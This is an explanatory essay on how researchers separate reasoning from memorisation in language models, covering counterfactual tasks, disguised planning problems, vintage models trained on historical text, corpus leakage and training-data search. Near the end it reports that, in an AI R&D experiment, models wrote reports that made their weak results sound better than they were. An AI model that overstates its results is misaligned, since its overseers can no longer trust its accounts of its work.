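A high score on a familiar test doesn't show which method a model has learned. Researchers can find out more by changing the task in a way called controlled novelty. They keep what a reasoner would rely on, such as the rule for carrying in addition, and change what a model would rely on if it used memory or surface cues, such as the sums that people write down most often. This can work even when the training corpus is secret, as long as the researchers know what makes the new task unusual.

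An altered task tests a deflationary claim only if someone says beforehand how far the score should fall. For example, 27 + 15 is 42 in base 10 but 43 in base 9, where a column carries as soon as it reaches nine. A model that merely recalls base-10 sums should fail whenever the two answers differ. A model that recalls the base-10 answer and changes it slightly should do better on 27 + 15 than on 58 + 67, where the answer goes from 125 to 136. A model that interpolates should do better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. A model with a general method should do about equally well in every base, with a few more errors where there is more to carry.

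### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, ran this experiment as one of eleven pairs of familiar and altered tasks. GPT-4's scores on two-digit addition, in percent, were:

| Condition | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
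| Step-by-step reasoning after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

The researchers also checked that GPT-4 had understood the instruction by asking it which number follows a given one. In base 9 it answered correctly 90% of the time, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy.

Without examples, GPT-4 scored higher in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, as interpolation predicts. But sixteen examples closed most of the gap, and they could not have contained the answers to a thousand test sums. GPT-4 must have been able to apply some general method after seeing it demonstrated.

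Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on longer numbers. With four digits, it still got 83.4% of sums right in base 10 but only 14.6% in base 9. They took the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation. GPT-4 seems unlikely to have memorised whole sums, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, far more than people have any reason to write out. A well-practised procedure that works only in base 10 would explain the scores better. The researchers allow for this, since they conclude that models often rely on narrow procedures that do not transfer. A large drop on an altered task is therefore evidence that an ability is narrow, but it is not enough to show that the model was reciting answers.

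Their chess task is more favourable to the sceptic. GPT-4 correctly judged whether four-move openings were legal 87.8% of the time. When the knights and bishops swapped starting places, its accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, though it could state the new starting places perfectly.

More recent models are better at unusual arithmetic but have not mastered it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem, with numbers of up to ten digits. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40% of the problems. Because the two tasks differ in operation as well as base, comparing them does not isolate the effect of the unfamiliar base.

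On three-digit addition in base 7, the smallest model solved 8% of problems at the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. Two such numbers have 587 possible sums, so 32 random guesses would succeed at most about 5% of the time. The model evidently had some method that got it close to the answer but often went wrong along the way. Someone who looked only at the first attempts would have concluded that it could hardly add in base 7.

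### Fresh copies of a school test

GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. In 2024, researchers led by Hugh Zhang at Scale AI wrote a new test, GSM1k, with more than a thousand problems of the same style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, as Sharma and Chopra (2026) note in *EsoLang-Bench*. The leading models of the time scored almost the same on both tests. A model that had only memorized the answers to GSM8K would have done far worse on GSM1k. But the new problems resembled the old ones by design, so GSM1k could not test whether the models interpolated between thousands of similar exercises.

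GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers published later that year, changed more. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled in new names and numbers. The models generally did worse when only the numbers changed. The researchers also added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Such clauses cut scores by up to 65%, though OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview lost only about 17 points.

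A model that subtracts five is probably following a cue, since almost every number in a school problem matters. The cue hypothesis correctly predicts this. But this doesn't show that the model solved the ordinary problems by that cue alone, because the cue doesn't determine whether to add, double or divide the numbers.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested three reasoning models on 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages. They cut off each model's written reasoning at various points and made the model answer immediately. In English, French and Chinese, the models were right about 20% of the time before writing any reasoning. Averaged over all the cut-off points, the largest model's accuracy was 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili on the same problems. On harder competition problems, early correct answers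 almost disappeared. The researchers attribute the early answers to a mixture of partial memorisation and unwritten calculation. Either could produce a correct answer on an unaltered question, so a test to separate them has to change the numbers as well as the language.

*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) compares models' answers to the same questions about an original database and a version with changed entries. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both when it only had to look something up, but it did 10 points worse on the changed database when questions needed more steps, and 19 points worse on the hardest questions. The gaps were smaller but still present in stronger models.

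One explanation is that the model replaces the table's entries with memorized ones. If GPT-5.4-Mini's wrong answers tend to match the correct answers for the original database, it is relying on memory. If its errors are scattered, the unfamiliar entries may just make a long calculation harder to check.

### When the altered task measures something else

Changing a task can make it harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The best example comes from a dispute about analogies between strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, then pqr should change to pqs, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Now suppose the alphabet begins x, y, l, k, w. If xyl changes to xyk, then ylk should change to ylw.

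In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell recounts how she and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models problems with shuffled alphabets like this one. People solved them about as well as the originals, while the models did substantially worse. Several researchers took such results as evidence that the models had succeeded on ordinary letter strings by approximate retrieval.

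In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) suspected that GPT-4 struggled with shuffled-alphabet analogies because it had trouble counting. These analogies require finding each letter's position in a list. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were, it was right only 10.8% of the time. They then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the positions and solved the analogies about as well as people did. When they told the same version not to run code, its score fell to 22.5%, close to ordinary GPT-4's 21.7%.

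A sceptic can reply that the code turned an unfamiliar problem about letters into a familiar one about numbers, whose answer GPT-4 could then retrieve. Webb and colleagues agree that the code converted the problem, and point out that people also solve hard problems by restating them in familiar terms. The researchers had not told GPT-4 to restate the problem. GPT-4 may still have retrieved the answer to the numerical version, but its failure on shuffled alphabets is no longer evidence that it did. Webb and colleagues limit their conclusion to analogies and do not rule out approximate retrieval in other kinds of reasoning.

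A similar reversal happened in 2026 with programming. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems and asked five leading models to solve them in languages that hobbyists invented to be awkward. Brainfuck, for instance, has eight commands, and a Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. No model scored above 11.2% in the awkward languages, even when given worked examples or error messages from up to five failed attempts. Sharma and Chopra concluded that the models lacked basic familiarity with the languages.

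Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six coding agents on four of the same languages. The agents could edit files and run programs as they worked. According to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), a blog post on the study, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. The strongest agents often wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code, and then debugged the Python. Forbidding this approach cut scores by up to 63 percentage points.

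GPT-5.4 went from almost complete failure to almost complete success on the same kind of problem. The earlier failure had shown that it could not write Brainfuck directly with little chance to test its code, and most professional programmers couldn't either. The later success doesn't rule out recall, because people have published programs that translate other languages into Brainfuck. A language invented after the model's training ended would be a better test. If the agents depend on memorized translators, they should do much worse in that language.

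### Disguised blocks and nonsense words

Kambhampati's group tested his claim about retrieval with a disguised version of Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise in which a hand moves one block at a time until the stacks match a target. The group kept the rules but changed the names, so that picking up a block became "attack" and a block on top of another became an object that "craves" another. Both versions are equally easy for an ordinary planning program. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and fewer than 5% of the disguised ones, much as Kambhampati had expected.

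Reasoning models then did better than that result suggested they would. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found in 2025 that GPT-5 could solve about as many standard planning tasks as a strong conventional planner. GPT-5 and rival language models still did worse when the names were disguised, but the drop was smaller than in earlier models, and evidently much smaller than in GPT-4.

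Disguising a task removes its familiar words, but a model might still recognise its structure. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas have shown how much models can do with structure alone. They replaced a passage's content words, such as nouns and verbs, with random pronounceable strings. They kept the word order, the grammatical endings and small words like "if" and "the", then asked a model to translate the result into English.

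One passage began "In the Staught Splunk" and described what happens when a "strith phlaint" conflicts with a "sprarb phlaint". Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that the passage was about federal law overriding state law in the United States, but it wrote about cigarette warnings where the original had medical device labels.

That passage had appeared in the supplement to a published paper, so the model might have been trained on it. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas therefore also used texts too recent to be in any training corpus. One was an article about an American football player, which they tested on the day it appeared. They had left the numbers in place, which helped Gemini recover the "88 receptions for 884 yards" and the one-year, $12 million deal. But Gemini named the wrong teams and said the player had been put on waivers, where the article called him underpaid.

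The other was a Reddit post by someone who had bought Dutch breakfast bacon and wondered whether it was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned this into a question about the flavouring MSG from a Chinese grocery. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef, which is very close to the original.

They also had a model play *The Gostak*, a text adventure written in an invented vocabulary. Models that had no web access and had not played the game could not translate any of its words. After about ten minutes of play, the model had worked out that a "dape" is a command. It could not have inferred this from the spelling, so it must have learned the meaning from how the game used the word.

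In the most extreme test, the researchers replaced every content word of the legal passage with "BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro still recovered the topic and wrote that Massachusetts had passed a law about cigarette packages. The original also names Massachusetts, although nothing in the blanked text identifies the state. The model could have picked up the name from the published passage during training, or equally from a well-known 2001 case in which the Supreme Court struck down some of Massachusetts's rules on cigarette advertising because federal law overrode them. The football article and the Reddit post are better evidence. However, the researchers offer them as illustrations ahead of a fuller study, so they do not show how often models succeed.

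Verbatim recall cannot explain how models translated an article published the same day, but interpolation can. On this account, models reconstruct a passage by fitting its structure to common patterns. Their mistakes are consistent with this, because where a passage gave too little information, they filled in what such texts usually say. The account specifies a mechanism, so it can be used to predict errors. For example, models should replace unusual details with usual ones, and they should do better with more context.

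This is good evidence that the models match patterns, but it gives limited support to a sceptic who claims that they do only that. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think human thought works largely the same way. They compare the models' feat to reading a blurred word in a sentence, and suggest that people manage logic and mathematics with the help of notation, diagrams and language. In their sense of the term, pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence. A sceptic can accept that and still maintain that reasoning requires something more, but then has to say what it is and show that the models lack it, which these experiments do not do.

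The results also make disguised tasks harder to interpret. A model that recognises "attack" as a Blocksworld move and "craves" as a Blocksworld relation can translate the problem back and solve the familiar version. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark scientific discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, to test whether models can rediscover the solutions. If a model can identify a poem or a legal text from its grammar, it might identify a famous discovery from the structure of the problem. A safer design would also change the problem so that the historical solution no longer works.

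### Games that nobody has explained

François Chollet designed the ARC tests so that practice and stored knowledge would help as little as possible. The original test, from 2019, uses coloured-grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC. In late 2024, a pre-release version of o3 scored 87.5% on 100 puzzles that Chollet had kept back, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People could solve all of the games, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

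A sceptic will suspect that a model succeeds because it has practised. ARC Prize has published sample games, and a developer could build thousands more like them and reward a model for winning. Nwadike and colleagues would then expect much of the success to come from something like muscle memory. Such practice could explain why a model tries the arrow keys first, expects a key to open a door, or assumes that reaching a marked square ends the level. Success in a game whose rules contradict those habits would be harder to explain this way.

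To test that difference, designers who have not seen the practice games could write new ones, some with familiar rules and some with rules that no published game uses. If practice explains the scores, a model should do much better on the familiar games, even when people find both equally hard. Researchers could also count how many moves a model needs before it starts to act sensibly, since a player relying on old habits should waste many moves when those habits are wrong. A developer could go further and train two copies of a model, one with practice games and one without, much as other researchers have left material out of a training corpus.

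If the practised copy did better on every kind of game, including those with strange rules, then practice would have taught it how to investigate an unknown game. People who have played many games are also better at learning new ones. The sceptic would be right that the ability came from practice, but it would be a mistake to call it recall.

Exposure to similar games cannot by itself explain the gap between 100% and 70.3%, because Astra was the same model with the same training in both set-ups. Something about the set-up changed its score by about 30 points, much as code improved GPT-4's results on analogies. Astra may have had more practice with OpenAI's own tools, or the adapted set-up may have helped it keep track of what it had already tried. Either way, Astra can do better than 70.3% with suitable tools, but it may need them to reach 100%.

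### New compared with what?

Whether a task counts as novel depends on the measure of similarity, as it did for the river puzzles. Base 9 is numerically closer to base 10 than base 16 is, but people write about base 16 far more often. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, frequency predicted GPT-4's scores better than numerical closeness did. For altered guitar tunings, closeness to the standard tuning was mostly the better predictor, and scores fell as the tuning moved further from it. A sceptic who is allowed to choose the measure after seeing the scores can explain both results as interpolation.

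Frequency is easiest to measure when the training corpus is public. *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, an earlier essay by Mitchell, describes a study of models whose training corpus was known. The models were much better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared often in the corpus than with rarer ones. The researchers could count how often each number appeared, so they could not adjust their measure of frequency to fit the results.

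When a model's training data is secret, researchers can't count how often a language appears in it and have to use a substitute. Sharma and Chopra counted public code repositories on GitHub and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge-98 and 11 for Shakespeare. These counts explain the large difference in scores between Python and the rest, but not the differences among the rare languages. The best score in Befunge-98 was 11.2%, compared with 6.2% in Brainfuck, which has over twenty times as many repositories. No model solved any problems in Whitespace, but some solved a few in Shakespeare, which has fewer repositories. Scores must therefore depend on how awkward a language is as well as how rare it is.

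Altered tasks can be awkward for people too. Wu and colleagues concede that there may be no objective way to make an altered task exactly as hard as the original. For example, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. A musician asked for a note from a tune in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would do worse on their altered tasks if they had to hurry, but not if they had plenty of time. This hypothesis about people needs testing as much as the claims about models do.

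Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas give reasons to doubt that people's abilities are fully general. Nearly all the adults they tested could define an even number, yet people often mistake a number like 798 for an odd one. Some people who agree that any three-sided figure is a triangle leave out lopsided ones when asked to pick out triangles. If a lower score on unfamiliar examples proved that a model did not understand a concept, it would prove the same about these people. When given nonsense passages, models seem to recover more of the meaning than people do.

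It is therefore more informative to compare how far the scores of models and people drop when both have the same time and tools. If both score 95% on a familiar test and 80% on an altered one, the model's drop is no evidence that it lacks an ability that people have. If people stay at 95% while the model falls to 40%, the difference needs an explanation. Roughly this happened with the shuffled alphabets, and Webb and colleagues attributed the model's drop to difficulty with counting.

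Equal drops could still have different causes, so it helps to compare the mistakes too, as Halina recommends for animals. On the shuffled alphabets, 38% of GPT-4's wrong answers and 39% of people's followed a valid but less abstract rule.

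## Testing models whose training text leaves something out

If a model solves an altered version of a familiar question, a sceptic can suppose that the training corpus contained something similar, and whoever altered the question seldom knows the corpus well enough to rule this out. Researchers who choose the corpus themselves can rule it out by excluding all text on some subject and then testing the model on that subject. Whatever the model gets right must come from the question or from what it learned from other text.

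In the earlier example of the reworded test, an unchanged score favoured general ability by only 1.8 to 1 when there was an even chance that the corpus contained the new version. If researchers filter the corpus well enough to reduce that chance to 5%, the probability of an unchanged score under the recall hypothesis falls to 0.14, and the same score favours general ability by more than 6 to 1.

Filtering the training text doesn't rule out every deflationary claim. The model may still follow a cue in the question, or interpolate from the text that remains. But a sceptic who makes either claim has to identify the cue or the text, and anyone with the corpus can then check the claim.

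Telling an ordinary model to ignore everything after a certain date is much cheaper than training one without the later text, but models are bad at following this instruction. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, chose 900 historical events that Meta's Llama 3.3 could date correctly. They told the model that its knowledge ended in or before the year of the event, and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. The correct answer was no, but with a plain instruction the model gave it only 72% of the time. The best prompt they found raised this to 89.5%.

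Models did even worse when the later event affected the answer only indirectly. On such questions, GPT-4o kept to the cutoff 50.5% of the time, and only 25.1% of the time when asked to think step by step. Asai and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning brought up facts from after the cutoff. To be confident that a model isn't using some text, researchers have to leave it out of training.

### A model from 1930 attempts Python

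A vintage model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. The best-known example is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web.

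The programming language Python is a good test for such a model because it first appeared in 1991, and no author writing before 1931 had seen a program for an electronic computer. Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They put a few other randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples and gave each model 100 attempts at every problem. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

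They tested pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on old text and the other on the web. The models trained on old text did far worse, though they improved slowly and steadily with more training. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small modification of a program in the prompt.

The most interesting success involved a cipher. The prompt contained a function called `encode_shift`, which moves every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write `decode_shift`, which recovers the original. The central part of the encoding function is

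`(ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26`

Here `ord(ch) - ord("a")` turns a letter into a number, from 0 for "a" to 25 for "z". The function adds 5, and `% 26` takes the remainder after division by 26, so the alphabet starts again after "z". The letter "x" is 23, which becomes 28 and then 2, or "c". The vintage model copied the line and changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus. Its function subtracts 5 from 2, the number for "c", to get −3. In Python, the remainder of −3 after division by 26 is 23, so the function returns "x".

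Levine and colleagues think this success suggests that the model understands inverse functions, which is plausible. People wrote about ciphers and arithmetic long before 1931, so the model could have learned that decoding undoes encoding and that subtraction undoes addition. If it applied this to a notation that appeared only in the prompt, it generalised slightly beyond its training.

A sceptic could instead say that the model copies programs from the prompt with small random changes. Plus and minus signs appear in similar places in printed arithmetic, so replacing one with the other is a likely change. The model had 100 attempts. If it makes exactly this swap in 1% of copies, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. If it does so in 3% of copies, the chance is 95%.

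The sceptic's reading no longer depends on unseen training data, because the program that the model copied is in the prompt. Researchers could easily test this reading by counting how many of the 100 attempts contain the minus sign, since a model that understands the task should choose it much more often than one that hits on it by accident. They could also switch to a cipher where swapping a sign would not help. If the encoding function replaces each letter with its mirror image in the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "z" and "b" becomes "y", the decoding function is identical, so the model should change nothing. If the encoding function multiplies each letter's number by 5, the decoding function has to multiply by 21, because 5 × 21 = 105, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 26.

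Without such tests, the single success cannot decide between the two readings.

The other solved problems were all very simple, which makes the sceptic's reading a little more likely. Even on that reading, the model picked up enough of an unfamiliar notation from a few examples to write working code.

The modern twin is an imperfect comparison because the two models differ in more than the date of their text. Talkie does worse than the twin on standard tests on average, and removing the questions that would make no sense in 1930 closes only about half of the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that subject matter and scanning errors account for some of the rest. Computers transcribed the old text from printed pages, often badly. In a separate experiment, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same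 texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. A closer twin would be trained on modern books that had gone through the same scanning process.

Prose style also affects test scores. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They took a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, kept the questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite them in old-fashioned prose. With the rewritten questions, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Talkie's score hardly changed. Some of what looks like a lack of ability in a vintage model may therefore be unfamiliarity with modern English, just as modern models are hindered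 by old-fashioned prose.

### Later text that gets in

Keeping everything written after a certain date out of a training corpus is difficult. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three laws from his New Deal. The name might have been a good guess, since Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, but nobody could have guessed the titles of the laws. Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus with a program that looked for anachronistic phrases, but the program evidently missed some. Talkie also has information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

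Text written after the cutoff date gets into the training data through modern introductions and footnotes in old books, and through wrong dates in library catalogues. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to multi-volume series. The catalogue dated every volume by the year its series began, so volumes published long after 1913 passed the filter.

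Post-training can also bring in modern ideas. To teach talkie to hold a conversation, its developers first used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had one Claude model grade its replies and another converse with it. After this process, an earlier version wrote in bulleted lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting a reply as training material only if its words, apart from a short list of common function words, came from a source written before 1913.

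There are two main ways to look for leaks in a finished model. One is to measure how much later events surprise it, in bits per byte:

surprise = −log<sub>2</sub> P(text) / length of the text in bytes

A model's surprise at an event is higher when P(text), the probability it gives to a description of the event, is lower. Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found that vintage models' surprise began to rise for events around the models' cutoff dates. A modern Llama model's surprise stayed roughly flat.

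The other way is to ask the model about each event. The conversational version of talkie gave correct information, including the year, for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and none of the 1,025 later ones. If the year didn't have to be right, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%. With the year required, a version of TypewriterLM got 6.2% of the earlier events and one of the later ones (0.1%) right.

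These low figures are weak evidence that the training text is clean, because a model that recalls 6% of the events in its own period would probably also fail to mention most of what had leaked from later ones. TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model of London texts from 1800 to 1875, showed no leaks under the stricter rule, but it also didn't correctly recall any event from before its cutoff. Talkie's 0.0% doesn't prove that its corpus is clean either. Its answer about Roosevelt put two of the three New Deal laws in the wrong year, so a rule that requires the right year would have missed those two.

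In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) gives the clearest account of what such checks can miss. Lüshi-1840 is a model of classical Chinese whose training text was meant to include nothing written after 1840. The available collections give no publication dates, so Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of emperors' reigns up to the one current in 1840, it continued with the reign that began in 1851.

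Liu then redated the books and deleted passages that contained telltale later names. A search for the same names found almost none, but this only confirmed that the deletion had worked. Liu therefore searched for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules had not used, and found at least four whole books that seem to date from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924. The first search resembles accommodation because Liu had already fitted the corpus to it, whereas the second could easily have found later writing that the cleaning had missed.

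The surprise measurements did not reveal these books. Relative to a modern model, Lüshi-1840's surprise was about 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, while the ratio for other modern models was close to 1. But its surprise began to rise gradually well before 1840, which Liu connects with the court chronicles in its corpus stopping at 1820. When Liu added later chronicles to the corpus of a smaller model, the ratio fell from 1.33 to 1.16, and the results with and without them differed from the 1820s onward. The measurement therefore shows how well a corpus covers a period, and a few stray books hardly affect it.

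A leak is more likely to spoil an experiment when a small amount of text could supply the answer. A few misdated pages about the United Nations could not have taught talkie to write Python. If pages of Python had leaked in too, the model should sometimes write Python without any examples in the prompt, which researchers could check. A test of scientific discovery is much more vulnerable, because one paragraph from a later encyclopedia might give the discovery away.

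### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Talkie cannot be used for this test because its corpus runs to 1930 and contains plenty about relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest testing it on later work, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, a helicopter patent from 1935 and the 1942 patent for the process behind photocopiers.

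By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and argued that a person in a closed box could not distinguish gravity from acceleration. He used this argument to calculate that the sun would bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. General relativity later gave about 1.7, roughly twice as much. A model with a 1911 cutoff that answers 0.83 may therefore be repeating Einstein's paper. If it answers 1.7, either it has worked out a better theory or its training text includes later material. Researchers would need to see a derivation and search the corpus to tell which.

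The corpus would also have to include German, French and Italian text. Einstein published his papers in German, and much of the geometry he needed was in those three languages, so a model trained only on English text would lack much of what he had read. Testers would have to word the question carefully too, because asking whether matter might curve space and time gives the model the central idea of general relativity.

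Michael Hla built GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters trained on text written before 1900, with a similar aim. Hla wanted to see whether a model could reach the ideas of twentieth-century physics from earlier knowledge. Luo and colleagues note that its post-training used replies freely written by a modern language model. If GPT-1900 suggested that light comes in packets of energy, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that the idea came from those replies.

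But if it failed, we would learn very little. On a set of difficult school science questions, most with four possible answers, GPT-1900 scored 23.9%, no better than guessing, and Talkie scored 35.6%. A model at this level would almost certainly fail to discover general relativity even if much larger models could. Its failure is therefore about equally likely whether or not language models can make discoveries. Nearly all of the thousands of physicists who could read the same literature in 1911 also failed to find the theory.

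Weak post-training makes failures still harder to interpret. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, reports that the conversational version of talkie seems to struggle with tasks as complex as filling in a missing passage. A model that has trouble following the question may have learned more than its answer shows.

Larger vintage models would make failure more informative. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training one at the level of GPT-3, which they hoped to release that summer. They estimated they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But in September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest vintage models.

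People who believe that language models can make discoveries shouldn't blame every failure on the model's size. That explanation can become as flexible as explaining every success by saying that something like it was in the training data. They could avoid this by predicting how performance on easier problems will improve with scale. For example, they might predict how large a vintage model must be to write a ten-line Python program that isn't a modification of one in the prompt.

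### Small models trained from scratch

Researchers can control a corpus more completely if they write it themselves. Models trained on such a corpus are usually tiny, but no outside text can leak in, and the researchers know exactly which examples are missing.

Kabir Ahuja and colleagues (2025) did this with English grammar in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*. In "The zebra near the yak swims", the verb is singular because its subject, "zebra", is singular, but a model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would also get it right. If all the training sentences are like this, they fit both rules. The rules give different answers for "The zebra near the yaks", where the correct verb is "swims" but agreement with the nearest noun would give "swim". Researchers can find out which rule a model has learned by withholding such sentences from training and then testing the model on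 them.

Models trained to predict every word of their training sentences generally followed the grammatical structure rather than the nearest noun, while models trained with other objectives often did not. The sentences that distinguish the two rules were absent from training, so the models could not have recalled them, and the most obvious surface cue would have led to the wrong verb. This is strong evidence that next-word prediction can lead a model to learn a structural rule even when a simpler-looking rule fits all the training data.

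However, "simpler-looking" may be the wrong description. Ahuja and colleagues compared how compactly different grammars could describe a whole set of training sentences. The models tended to generalise by structure when a grammar with nested phrases gave the simplest description of the whole set, even though a rule about the nearest noun seems simpler on its own.

Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues (2025) found much weaker generalisation in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained small models from scratch to transform strings of letters and write out the intermediate steps. One operation shifted each letter along the alphabet, much as in talkie's cipher, and another moved the letters to different positions in the string. The models did almost perfectly on combinations of operations that were in their training data. They almost always failed on new combinations and on strings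 longer or shorter than those in training.

Sometimes a model wrote sensible-looking steps and then gave a wrong answer. It could also give a right answer after the wrong steps. Shifting the letters and then moving them produces the same string as doing the reverse, so a model trained on only one order could give the correct answer for the other while writing out the steps for the first. Further training on a small number of the new examples quickly fixed many of the failures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such a chain of thought reproduces patterns from training and doesn't reflect real reasoning.

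For these models, that conclusion is well supported. Retrieval with small changes predicts success near the training examples and failure elsewhere, and the researchers controlled what "near" meant. The implications for commercial models are less clear. A network trained only on strings of one length can fit its training data without learning a rule for every length, whereas commercial models are trained on a much wider variety of problems. That variety could lead them to learn more general procedures, or it could just give them more examples to retrieve and adapt.

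The two studies are compatible. Ahuja's models extended a rule to sentences absent from their training text, while Zhao's mostly failed to combine familiar operations in new ways. Whether a network generalises depends on its training data and how developers train it, so neither study can establish that all language models reason or that none do.

### A training method the models had not read about

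The failures of small models don't show whether the largest ones would do better. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment that avoids this problem by testing leading models. The research group Epoch AI asked them to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published in a paper the models had never seen. That technique, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

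The models could run experiments, and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the human technique produced, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their written reports made the results sound better than they were. Two newer models, which already knew of the technique, did better but did not fully solve the task.

This result fits the view that models depend heavily on having seen a solution, and a sceptic who had predicted it would deserve credit. Model size could explain GPT-1900's results, but it is an unlikely explanation here. The newer models may, however, have done better because they were more capable rather than because they had read about the technique. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to train two copies of one model and include the paper in only one copy's corpus. The newer models' results also suggest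 that knowing about a technique is not enough to make it work, so poor execution may partly explain the older models' failure.

The human technique was also a demanding standard, because Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, and most ideas researchers try do not improve results as much. To judge whether the models lack something that people have, we would need to know how often skilled researchers succeed given the same starting knowledge, time and computing budget. The experiment also covers only one technique in one field, and in the same year a language model solved the unit distance problem in mathematics.

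## Searching for a source behind a model's answer or discovery

Researchers can leave a paper out of a small model's training text, but nobody will retrain a leading commercial model to settle an argument about one proof. When the model already exists, they have to start from its answer and search for its source. The explanation "it was in the training data" requires both that the corpus contained the answer and that the model used it. A search can establish that the corpus contained the answer, but showing that the model used it takes other evidence.

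### Looking up the exact words

The corpus of an open model can run to trillions of tokens, far too many to read through for every question. Infini-gram, a search tool from 2024, avoids this by sorting the corpus in advance. Suppose the whole corpus is "the goat and the dove and the goat". Infini-gram numbers the eight words, then sorts these positions alphabetically by the text that begins at each one:

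| Position | Text from that position onward |
|---|---|
| 3 | and the dove and the goat |
| 6 | and the goat |
| 5 | dove and the goat |
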